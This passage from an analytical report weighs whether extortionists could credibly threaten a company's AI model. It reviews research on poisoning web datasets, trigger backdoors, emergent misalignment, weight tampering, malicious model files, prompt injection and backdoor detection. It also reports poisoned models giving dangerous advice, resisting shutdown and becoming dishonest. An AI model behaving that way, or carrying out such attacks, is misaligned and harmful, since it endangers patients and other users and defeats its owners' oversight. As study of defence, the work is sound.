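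Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, calculates a payment rate by comparing the ransom payments it can find with the number of attacks that criminals claim. Its rate was 63.8% for 2024, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, and 28% for 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Coveware's quarterly rates for 2024 were much lower than Chainalysis's, between 25% and 36%. Part of the fall in Chainalysis's rate comes from a 50% rise in claimed attacks, and criminals' claims are unreliable. Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*, describes a group that listed most of its victims in one batch in July 2026, apparently from older cases. Such listings lower the apparent payment rate for the year even if no more victims have refused to pay.

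The table adds Coveware's figures for the third quarter of 2025, from TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?*.

| Source | Period | Victims counted | Share who paid | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware | July–September 2025 | Its own cases | 23% overall, 19% for theft only | $140,000 |
| Coveware | April–June 2026 | Its own cases | 19% overall, 15% for theft only | $150,000 |
| Coveware | July–September 2026 | Its own cases | A little over 20% overall | $400,000 |
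| Chainalysis | 2025 | Attacks that criminals claimed | 28% | Nearly $60,000 |
| Sophos | Year before early 2026 | Surveyed organisations with encrypted data | 48% | $769,000 |

The medians differ so much partly because Sophos surveyed only organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees, while Chainalysis counts any payment it can trace. Averages are even less stable. Coveware's average payment was $1.88 million in the second quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the median, because a few law firms paid very large sums to keep stolen client files private. In the next quarter the average fell 45% while the median more than doubled.

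Attackers adjust their demands to the victim's size. In the Sophos survey, the median demand was about $140,000 for organisations with revenue under $50 million and $5.7 million for those above $5 billion. The median across the whole survey fell to $698,000, but *Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a later Sophos study in which demands on large companies rose. The share of victims who pay also varies by sector. In the main survey it was 72% for local and state government, 45% for healthcare, 40% for technology and telecoms, and 32% for retail. Sophos suggests that public bodies pay more often because they have to restore services quickly. A hospital that relies on a model for urgent decisions has less time to wait than a company that can switch off an optional chatbot.

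The first companies to receive a threat against a model may pay more often than the low rate for theft-only cases suggests. Coveware estimates that close to 25% of victims paid in the first mass data-theft campaign by the group CL0P, in early 2021, when extortion without encryption was still fairly new. Those victims had little confidence that they could work out what had been stolen, and many saw payment as a practical way to end the problem. Companies facing their first output threat could be in the same position.

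### How a ransom negotiation unfolds

*The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, by Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed study of the bargaining. They combined Dutch police files with an incident response company's records to get data on 481 successful attacks on organisations between 2019 and the start of 2023. They also analysed 237 negotiation transcripts from 23 ransomware groups.

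One paper divides a ransom negotiation into six stages. First the attacker decides whether to bargain or set a fixed price, and then the victim decides whether to reply. In the third and fourth stages, the attacker decides whether to offer a discount and how large to make it. In the fifth, the victim pays or refuses. If the victim pays, the attacker then either honors the deal or asks for more.

Victims who faced a high opening demand and then got a discount paid more often than victims who faced a low fixed price, which is the paradox in the title. Meurs and colleagues attribute this to differences between the victims in each group. Attackers set low fixed prices when they hit many victims cheaply and know little about them. They bargain when they expect a larger payment, and victims with a good alternative to paying drop out. Those who remain are the most likely to pay, so an attacker could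 not get the same result just by raising the price. In the transcripts, larger opening demands were associated with fewer payments after the researchers controlled for the number of messages.

Working backups made victims much less likely to negotiate or pay. Backups that restored only some or none of the data gave no measurable advantage over having no backups. A company whose saved checkpoints are all poisoned would be in the same position as a victim with no backups.

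None of the victims in the transcripts paid after ten messages or fewer, but about 45% paid after more than 100. A busy exchange can mean that a deal is close, and a victim who intends to pay has more to discuss, so this does not show that writing more messages causes payment. In the police and company records, negotiations that lasted more days were less likely to end in payment, perhaps because some long delays mean that a deal is failing.

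Bluffs make victims doubt threats. In one transcript, the group Akira told a victim that it was preparing a list of the data it had taken. A few messages later it admitted that it had taken none, and asked for $1 million to decrypt the files. It could still offer to unlock two or three files to prove that it could decrypt them.

The study is a limited guide to present prices. The incidents predate much of the shift towards theft without encryption, and police files over-represent larger and regulated organisations. The transcripts come only from prominent groups whose chats became public. The study also could not measure some things that probably matter, such as each group's reputation.

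### What decides the amount

*Ransomware Economics*, an earlier paper by Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, separates the decision to pay from the amount paid. Most victims pay nothing, so a single average ransom would mix the two decisions. The paper applies a hurdle model to 382 attacks from the same Dutch sources, first estimating whether a victim pays and then how much the payers pay.

Whether victims paid depended mainly on backups and the use of an incident response company, while the amount depended mainly on insurance, data theft and revenue. Insured victims paid about 2.7 or 2.8 times as much as uninsured ones, and victims of data theft paid 4.4 or 5.5 times as much as other victims (the paper gives two figures for each). A 1% increase in revenue went with a 0.12% increase in the ransom, so a company with ten times the revenue would pay only about a third more, other things being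 equal.

The data-theft result suggests that adding a second threat increases the ransom from victims who would have paid anyway more than it persuades others to pay. An attacker who has already locked Ostrey's model might therefore get a larger ransom by also threatening to corrupt its answers, even if few companies would pay over that threat alone. But the result is a correlation, and attackers may steal data mainly from victims they already expect to pay a large ransom.

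The later study found no sign that insurance makes victims more likely to pay, although insured victims got smaller discounts. Meurs and colleagues suggest that ransom cover makes paying cheaper while cover for lost business makes refusing cheaper, so the two effects cancel out. This fits the economic model of insurance described earlier.

### What experts expected AI to change

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI could help criminals carry out conventional attacks. Its baseline assumes that about 30% of ransomware victims pay. That figure comes from Chainalysis and Coveware, so it is not independent evidence about payment rates.

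Nine security experts made estimates for a scenario in which a fairly capable criminal group attacks small and medium-sized companies, then discussed their reasons and estimated again. One of their biggest disagreements was over whether AI would help attackers get paid. Some thought it could find more valuable data to use as leverage, or write more persuasive messages for criminals with poor English. Others argued that payment depends on company policy, and that the police have professional negotiators who would be far better than an AI. The study did not test whether payment depends on company policy.

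When discussing the size of ransoms, some experts said that "nastier" ransomware might target healthcare and threaten to harm patients, which is close to the threat against Ostrey's chatbot. The experts who expected little change replied that attackers already base their demands on what a company can afford, since asking for more may make it shut down. If they are right, an attacker could not get $20 million from Ostrey by threatening $20 million of harm to its patients.

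### When payment does not end the threat

In the Dutch records, 119 of the 481 victims (24.7%) paid. Of those who paid, three (2.5%) never received a key, and another eight (6.7%) received one that was late or did not work properly at first. At least nine (7.6%) faced a further demand. If these groups do not overlap, about one payer in six had one of these problems. Meurs and colleagues consider these outcomes relatively rare and conclude that attackers mostly honour their agreements.

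Attackers occasionally broke their word, which could be expensive for the victim. In 2021, one company with no backups paid €10,000, and the attacker then claimed that the price was per server and demanded about €1.3 million. The company refused and spent €2.5–3.5 million on recovery. A manufacturer that received only one of three keys persuaded the attacker to hand over the others by pointing out that failing to deliver would damage the attacker's reputation.

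Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion*, an earlier edition of the review, cites a survey with a much worse result, in which 69% of organisations that paid reported more than one attack. This does not show that paying caused the later attacks or that the same criminals carried them out. Veeam also sells backup software, so it has a commercial interest in discouraging ransom payments. The Dutch study counted further demands over the same attack, which is closer to r, the chance of harm after payment in the payment formula.

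But the Dutch figures are good evidence about r only for encryption, because victims of theft cannot check whether attackers have deleted their data. Meurs and colleagues found further demands, but none involved stolen data that an attacker had kept after promising to delete it. This does not show that the attackers deleted the data.

The group LockBit is the clearest example. In February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and other police forces took over its systems and found data from paying victims that the group had promised to delete. Coveware reports that many advisers had recommended paying LockBit because they thought it had a strong financial reason to keep its word. In the payment formula, they had assumed a low r because they had seen few leaks, but they knew only that LockBit had not yet published the data.

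A group can also expose its victims by accident. The Silent Ransom Group steals files and demands money to keep them private, but its internal chats leaked in 2026 and identified several victims that had paid to keep their incidents secret. A company that pays for silence about a poisoned model runs the same risk, and a leak would show customers that the model may be poisoned and that the company knew.

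In June 2026 a new group called Icarus stole sales records belonging to customers of Klue, a company that collects market intelligence for other businesses. Klue told customers that Icarus said it was taking steps to delete the records. Coveware says only that a payment was "purportedly" made. A different group then posted what appeared to be some of the same data and demanded a ransom, and reports suggested that Icarus had been hacked. If so, Icarus might have meant to keep its promise and still failed to protect the victims. Another criminal could get hold of a login to a company's chatbot, or the trigger for a backdoor, in the same way.

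Ray Umerley, Coveware's chief information security officer, advises boards to ask whether payment would change the probability, timing or severity of later harm. The change in probability is p − r in the payment formula. A known group's record helps a negotiator answer Umerley's question, but many groups have no record. Pogorelec reports that 42 of the 117 groups that claimed victims in the third quarter of 2026 had no previously known victims.

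## Experiments on making a model misbehave or tainting a dataset

A victim has to judge whether the attacker could carry out the threat before asking whether the attacker will keep a promise. In the payment formula, q is the chance that the attacker has the power they claim. Ransom records contain no evidence about q for output or tainted-artefact threats. But researchers have spent years making models misbehave on purpose, and their results show which claims are plausible, how long an attack takes to work and how easily the owner could undo it.

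### The routes and how quickly they work

The table lists the routes by which an attacker can reach the parts of an AI system described earlier, roughly in order of the access each requires. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | When the effect appears | How the owner can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | None to the victim's systems, only a web page, an expired domain or a site that anyone can edit | After the developer next collects data and trains a model, often months later | Retrain without the poisoned data, or return to an older model |
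| Fine-tuning data | An employee's, contractor's or supplier's access to the examples | After the next fine-tuning run | Discard the result and fine-tune the original model again on clean examples |
| Stored weights | Permission to write to the model store | When the serving machines next load the file | Restore a copy known to be clean |
| Live instructions | Permission to edit the system prompt or configuration | At the next request | Restore the approved text and close the login |
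| Retrieved documents | Often only the ability to send or publish something that the system indexes | When a user's question brings the document up | Delete the document |

Attackers who get closer to the running system see results sooner, but the owner can also undo those results sooner. Ordering attacks by access is approximate, because a document in a retrieval store acts on a live system but can be easier to plant than a fine-tuning example. In *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also arrange attacks partly by the access they need, and warn that the levels overlap and one attack can combine several.

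The route also determines what an attacker can sell. Someone who can edit Ostrey Health's system prompt can offer not to edit it, but someone whose poisoned documents have already gone into Ostrey's model cannot take them out and can sell only information, such as a list of the documents or the trigger for a backdoor. Suppose retraining would cost Ostrey $500,000 if it had to recheck all its data, but $100,000 if it knew which documents to remove. The list would then be worth at most $400,000, and less if Ostrey doubted it was complete.

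### Poisoning the public web

By 2023, hundreds of papers had explored what poisoned data could do to a model, but most assumed that an attacker could get the data into the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined this assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and described two ways an attacker could do this.

One way to taint a dataset is to buy expired domains on its list of web addresses, a method that MITRE's catalogue now covers. Carlini and colleagues called this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the user see different content at the same address. They calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, for $60. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets they examined. Older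 lists were easier to poison because more of their domains had expired. The attacker could not change the captions, which are part of the list itself.

The other way, frontrunning, works on datasets that copy a site such as Wikipedia at regular intervals. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time will probably be gone before the page is copied. But Wikipedia's copying process visited articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could work out when it would reach a given page and make the edit just before then. The edit would stay in the copy even after volunteers removed it from the site.

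Carlini and colleagues did not poison any data and knew of no real attack on a dataset of this kind. They told the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted integrity checks. The publisher supplies a digital fingerprint of each file, which lets users reject any file that has changed. These checks also reject files with harmless changes, such as pictures that a website has resized. The researchers supplied the same protection for the most popular download tool and warned Wikipedia about the timing problem. Later researchers have assumed that an attacker can get some text into a training set and have studied how much the attack needs to succeed.

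### The 250-document study

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that attacks need a near-constant number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed share of the training data. Most researchers had measured poison as a share. Larger models train on more data, so a fixed share means more documents, which made the attack seem less practical as models grew. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

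Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random fragments of words. The aim was to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase but write normally otherwise.

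The researchers measured the attack's effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and they counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size showed rises above 200 by the end of training. The attack failed with 100 documents. It worked almost equally well on the largest and smallest models, although the largest had read more than 20 times as much clean text. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

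Souly and colleagues' result shows that one person could write enough text to tie a behaviour to a phrase, and that a developer cannot count on a huge training set to dilute that text. It doesn't show that 250 web pages could make Ostrey's chatbot dangerous, because the behaviour they tested was producing gibberish, which is very different from the content in an output threat. They chose gibberish because they could measure it during the initial training, whereas a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests often shows up only after fine-tuning. Gibberish is probably also easy to teach, since the model only has to abandon its usual predictions. To recommend a fatal dose of a painkiller, a model has to produce fluent text with particular content, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more documents.

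In a smaller experiment, the team taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, which came closer to meaningful output. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. The backdoor slowly weakened when the researchers continued training the model on clean data.

Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, so an extortionist who cites their study in a ransom note shows only that the claim is not absurd. The study did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start of training would survive the long further training that commercial chatbots go through before release. Its largest model was also small by the standards of current commercial systems.

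### Medical misinformation without a trigger

Poisoned data can also shift a model's ordinary answers without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens (the word fragments a model reads) with false medical text. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, but they scored as well as clean models on the public tests that developers commonly use for medical AI.

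Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, reports that researchers used a chatbot to generate 2,000 false articles about vaccines for $5. Replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with these articles increased harmful content by 4.8%. The amount of poisoned text is of the same order of magnitude as the roughly 420,000 tokens in the 250-document study.

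The experiment was artificial in ways that matter when judging a threat. According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, the researchers inserted the false articles directly into the training process instead of publishing them on the web for a developer to collect. The experiment therefore did not test whether the articles would get past the filters that developers apply to web text. The models had 1.3 or 4 billion parameters, and the researchers tested them by having them complete phrases such as the name of a vaccine followed by "risks". A clinic's chatbot would normally be larger and would have had further training.

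Alber and colleagues sorted the parts of The Pile, a public training set, by whether a stranger could add such articles to them. They classed general web pages, code-sharing sites and discussion forums as vulnerable, and medical research abstracts and Wikipedia as stable. They noted, though, that a well-timed edit to Wikipedia could still get through, as Carlini and colleagues had warned.

The researchers also built a filter that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives its precision as 81.3%, so nearly one in five of the passages it flagged was harmless. A company could use such a filter to limit the damage while it retrained the model, even if it didn't know which documents were false.

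### Fine-tuning data and harmful requests

Fine-tuning uses far fewer examples than initial training, and developers often buy these examples from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate such a contractor, although researchers have studied the practical side of this much less than they have studied poisoning websites.

In another part of the study, the researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of harmless conversations, refusals of harmful requests, and poisoned examples in which a trigger followed a harmful request and the model complied. The fine-tuned model refused harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5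 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Phrases that resembled the trigger rarely worked, and the model's general abilities hardly changed.

Here the content is harmful, but it reaches only people who know the trigger and ask for something harmful, so Ostrey's patients would never see it. To turn such a backdoor into a public scandal, the attacker would have to publish the trigger so that strangers could use it and post the results.

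### Emergent misalignment

Some fine-tuning data makes a model misbehave with everyone. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained unrequested security flaws. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment because the examples contained none of this broader misbehaviour. It did not appear when they used secure code, or when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also describes.

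Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the result with other kinds of data in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. Every set of wrong advice caused misalignment, while the matching sets of correct advice did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than cartoonishly wrong advice.

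To find out why, Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. One pattern became much more active in the misaligned models. In ordinary text, the same pattern was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. When the researchers strengthened it in a normal GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers, and when they weakened it in a misaligned model, the answers became less malicious. They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that when it is fine-tuned on bad answers, a nasty character fits the examples better, so the model also adopts that character's other habits.

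*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports the same effect, with models giving misaligned answers about 17% to 35% of the time, depending on the model and the subject of the training data. Fine-tuning also suppressed internal features associated with refusing requests and responding to people in crisis, which would be especially worrying in a chatbot for patients.

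Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could poison a dataset with wrong but innocent-looking data, which could get past filters that search for malicious content. However, the attacker would need a lot of it. In Wang and colleagues' data mixtures, a quarter of the health advice had to be wrong before misalignment appeared, and three-quarters of the code had to be insecure. The damage was also easy to repair, at least by their measure of misalignment. About 120 examples of secure code lowered the misaligned model's score from well above 10% to 0.1%.

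Dubiński and colleagues found that both of those reassuring results depend on which questions the tester asks. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, both models looked almost perfectly behaved, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. The researchers then used a system prompt to ask for answers in the form of Python code. With only 20% insecure code in the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%. Further training on 10,000 good conversations did not reliably remove the problem.

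Recipes gave the same kind of result. In one dataset, 20% of the recipes were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. A model trained on it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and none to a user who was bored on a road trip. This works like a backdoor, except that the trigger is a whole subject that any user might mention. An attacker could tell Ostrey which subject is the trigger, but could not stop patients from finding it first.

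### An owner framed by its own model

The idea of using a model to incriminate its owner is older than ChatGPT. In *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models*, Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021) showed how an attacker could poison an image classifier so that it secretly performed a second task. They argued that this could make the owner appear responsible for an illegal or unethical service. In one of their examples, an attacker turns a harmless public classifier into a tool for recognising faces in pornographic films.

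The attacker first pairs each answer in the secret task with one of the classifier's normal answers. An animal classifier might output "cat" to mean one person's name and "dog" to mean another's. The attacker then disguises the secret task's images as normal training images and adds them to the training data. After training, the attacker submits disguised images and translates the answers back. In the easiest tests, the hijacked models recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy and lost less than 1% of their accuracy on their original task. With more complicated secret tasks, accuracy fell to 58.6% and 73.7%.

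Both the owner and everyone else would struggle to notice this. A customer who used the classifier normally would see nothing illegal, so the attacker would have to reveal the secret task and persuade people that the owner had built it. Salem and colleagues did not discuss ransom. The other motive they suggested was saving money by running a service on somebody else's model.

*CAMH* (2024) removed the requirement that the secret task have no more possible answers than the original one. Large language models have made this kind of hijacking less necessary. A general chatbot can already do thousands of tasks, so a criminal who wants to use one for free can steal an access key, and a criminal who wants to embarrass the owner can look for wording that gets around its safeguards.

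### Stored weights and the systems that hold them

An attacker who can write to the weights file can plant false information without waiting for anyone to train a model. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) planted chosen false medical facts in a language model by altering 1.1% of its weights. The model repeated the false facts in its answers and performed as well as before on other medical tasks. Editing the weights gives an attacker much finer control than poisoning web pages, because the attacker picks the fact and can check the result before putting the file back.

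A very small addition can spoil a model's general behaviour. Wang and colleagues describe experiments by Turner and colleagues, who produced emergent misalignment with an adapter attached to a single component of a model. Some of their models, with as few as 14 billion parameters, gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time. If a company has published its model's weights, anyone can do this on a private copy. Zhang and colleagues point out that no provider keeps a record of what people do to a downloaded model. The attacker then needs the company's publishing account only when releasing the altered model.

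These experiments begin with an attacker who already has the model's weights. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* shows how intruders can get that far, describing seven scenarios that IBM's security testers carried out in authorised tests for clients. All seven relied on valid credentials, which the testers obtained, for example, by tricking an employee or finding a password left in a shared file or a public code repository. In one, a data scientist's working documents contained the password to the company's model store in plain text. In another, the testers changed a file of training code, which the company's automated systems then fetched and ran.

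With these footholds, the testers copied finished models out of the stores, which required only read permission. In two scenarios they used write permission to replace a stored model with one they had altered. Hawkins calls this "model poisoning", but the testers had added code that gave them control of the computer that loaded the file, and had not changed the model's answers. Write permission would also have let them install different weights. IBM's *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, an earlier project, covered tampering with training data through an employee's compromised account.

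The technique of putting harmful code into a model file was already a few years old by then. In *Weaponizing ML Models with Ransomware*, Wickens, Janus and Bonner (2022) asked whether a criminal could deliver ransomware inside a model that people download from a public site, and whether security software would notice. Their employer, HiddenLayer, reported in *Machine Learning is the New Launchpad for Ransomware* that it had a working demonstration and that many security companies' products did not detect the technique at the time. HiddenLayer sells protection for AI systems, so it had a reason to publicise the danger. But criminals have since uploaded many malicious model files to Hugging Face, and Hawkins's tests relied on the same weakness.

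### Live instructions and retrieved documents

Researchers have had less need to prove that editing a system prompt changes a model's behavior, because developers train models to follow it. An intruder who can edit the prompt can change a chatbot's tone, its subject or the facts it relies on, and see the result at once. The main obstacle is the model's safety training. A well-trained model may refuse an instruction to recommend a fatal dose, but it is less likely to reject a false dosing table that looks like it came from the clinic running the chatbot.

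Safety training is not a dependable barrier either. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* notes that specially written prompts still draw harmful output from commercial models with many safeguards. In Dubiński and colleagues' tests, the Python prompt brought out bad behaviour that earlier fine-tuning had left in the model. The prompt contained no harmful instruction, so a reviewer would have had no reason to object to it.

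An attacker can achieve the same effect with less access by hiding instructions in documents the system retrieves, a technique called indirect prompt injection. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* says this is often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data for medical systems that search documents or take actions. The attacker needs no expertise in training models and can try again within minutes if a document fails. But the instructions reach only users whose questions retrieve the document, and the owner can usually see in the logs which document the system retrieved.

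### Extortionists and saboteurs

Researchers have mostly assumed a saboteur, who wants the damage to last and so benefits if nobody looks for it. Salem and colleagues required that the owner not notice the hijacking, and Souly and colleagues assumed an attacker who wants the backdoor to stay hidden. An extortionist, however, needs the victim to see an effect, to believe that the sender of the demand caused it, and to believe that the sender can prevent more of it.

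The medical misinformation study is the clearest example of a result that suits sabotage. A 4.8% increase in harmful content could hurt many patients, but it would be hard to distinguish from the mistakes language models make anyway. An attacker who claimed responsibility could show Ostrey the false articles, but that would prove only that the articles existed, not that they had changed the model. The attacker also could not offer to switch the effect off. An accusation of poisoning could still frighten customers.

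Emergent misalignment is far more visible, but the attacker cannot control when it appears or what the model says. Ostrey's staff would probably see the worse answers in testing, before any patient did, and could go back to the previous version. They could not identify a particular attacker from the answers, since a careless supplier's bad data could produce the same behaviour. This would make it easier for an opportunist to claim responsibility for somebody else's mistake.

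A backdoor with a secret trigger suits extortion better than any other attack through training data. The model behaves normally until the attacker chooses to act, and someone who supplies a phrase that works when similar phrases do not almost certainly helped plant the backdoor. Planting it is difficult, however. An attacker who poisons web pages must do so months in advance and cannot be sure which developers will collect them, and later training may weaken the backdoor. A contractor who supplies fine-tuning data to one known company would have a much better chance.

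Split-view poisoning would make a poor extortion threat, because the dataset's publisher can delete the affected addresses from its list or add integrity checks for less than almost any ransom. It does give an attacker unusual control, since whoever owns the expired domains can prove it and can restore the original pictures at any time before somebody downloads the altered ones.

The most useful methods for an extortionist require the least research. An intruder with write access to a system prompt or a model store can make the model give a shocking answer, then restore the original overnight. IBM's tests suggest that a stolen password is sometimes enough to gain that access. But a live demonstration also helps the owner trace the access, so the intruder has to collect the money before the owner finishes tracing it.

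## Experiments on finding and removing the damage

Suppose someone emails Ostrey Health claiming that its model is poisoned. Ostrey has the weights and perhaps the training data, so it can examine the model far more closely than a customer could. But it doesn't know the trigger, or what the trigger would make the model do. If it buys the trigger or a list of poisoned documents from the attacker, it still has to work out whether there are others.

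Researchers can now find many simple backdoors without knowing the trigger, but no tool can show that a model has no backdoor. A theorem from 2022 shows that, for some models, no practical test can rule out a backdoor, provided that a standard assumption in cryptography holds.

### The undetectable-backdoor theorem

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding loan applications. The company returns a model that does well on the bank's test cases, but keeps a secret key. The company can use the key to get any application approved by changing a few trivial details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It could sell this service to people the bank would have turned down.

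A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model. The strength of the guarantee depends on what the bank is allowed to examine.

If the bank can only submit applications and read the answers, the company can use digital signatures to hide a backdoor in any model. The company keeps a secret key that produces signatures and adds a checker to the model. The checker uses the matching public key to test whether part of each application is a valid signature, and if it is, overrides the normal answer. Nobody without the secret key can forge a signature, so nobody else can find even one application on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers. But a bank that opened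 the model file might notice the checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

Their stronger result holds even when the bank can see all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer, whose units the company sets at random and never trains. Each unit computes cos(2π(g·x + b)), where x is the application written as a list of numbers, g is a list of random numbers and b is a random shift. An honest company draws the numbers in g from a bell curve, but a dishonest one draws them so that, for some secret list s, g·s is always close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to an application then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the model's decision. The company can do everything else exactly as the bank specified, on the bank's own data.

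To catch this, the bank would have to tell the doctored random numbers from ordinary ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an efficient way of doing so would solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers, and have based new encryption methods on that belief. A weakness of the backdoor is that anyone who sees one application before and after the change can work out s and use it on other applications.

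The theorem shows that undetectable backdoors exist, but it doesn't cover most backdoors that an extortionist could plant. The stronger proof applies to small networks with random hidden units, not to the language models behind chatbots. It also requires the attacker to control the random numbers used in training, and someone who slips documents into a dataset doesn't control them. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves thought that data poisoning would probably leave detectable traces. The result is most worrying for a company that lets an untrusted supplier train its model.

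### Why poisoned data cannot hide a cryptographic key

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who controls only the labels on poisoned training examples cannot plant a trigger-recognition rule that nobody else could reconstruct.

Poisoning works only if the model can learn the attacker's secret rule from labelled examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would also have been too hard for the model to learn from the poisoned data. In tests on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, an easily learned rule let the attacker plant a working backdoor and the defender reconstruct the rule. When the rule was as hard as a cryptographic problem, both the attack and the defence did no better than chance.

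This is of limited help to Ostrey. The defender needs many examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor, and an extortionist has no reason to supply hundreds of working triggers. The proof covers reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting whether a backdoor exists. It also doesn't cover intruders who edit the weights directly, which is how researchers have hidden cryptographic keys in models.

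### How much a reader can learn from the training data

An experiment published in November 2026 suggests that if Ostrey asked experts to read its fine-tuning data, they would often miss the problem. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search for datasets that look ordinary but make a model misbehave in ways a reader would not expect. Researchers previously had only a few dozen examples, which they had made by hand or found by accident.

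The team chose eight behaviours, including threatening the user, resisting shutdown and answering as if it were the nineteenth century. Software generated or selected candidate datasets of about 150 questions and answers each, then fine-tuned a small model on each dataset to see whether the behaviour appeared. The main search methods also used language models to judge whether a dataset looked natural and whether its effect was easy to guess. Because this kind of search can favour datasets that score well only with the judges it used, the researchers had different, stronger models score the results again. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 still raised the behaviour above its normal rate.

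One of these datasets contains everyday questions with no connection to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies. Some of the 6,575 datasets are less well disguised, because the researchers kept every one that produced its behaviour. They published scores for how natural and surprising each one is. For 20% of the datasets, none of the three AI auditors picked the right behaviour from a list of the eight. The search used a small model, but 72% of the datasets also produced their behaviour in all five of the other models tested.

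The researchers then gave 64 of the datasets to machine-learning researchers, 21 of whom passed an attention check. Each participant read eight datasets and, for each one, picked a behaviour from the same list. In 63% of trials, they picked a behaviour that the dataset did cause. Guessing at random would have scored 50%, because many datasets caused several of the behaviours. A frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 86%.

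A stricter count accepts only the behaviour that the search aimed for. On that count, the researchers scored 21% and the model scored 57%, while guessing would score 12.5%. Much of the difference between the model's two scores comes from one answer, that the dataset would make a model resist shutdown, which was true of two-thirds of the datasets. The 57% is therefore probably a better measure of how well the model analysed each dataset.

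Ostrey's reviewers would have a harder task than the participants, who knew that every dataset had a side effect and had only eight to choose from. The reviewers would not know whether there was anything to find, and they would have far more than 150 examples to read. But participants spent a median of only 2.6 minutes on each dataset, and a paid reviewer would take longer. An extortionist couldn't rely on such a dataset, because the effects were often modest and some disappeared when the researchers retrained the model.

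Side effects like these also occur without an attacker. Ye and colleagues cite a business-skills dataset that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 and that turned out, after the model's release, to have made it more dishonest. So whoever sent the email may not have caused a strange habit in Ostrey's model.

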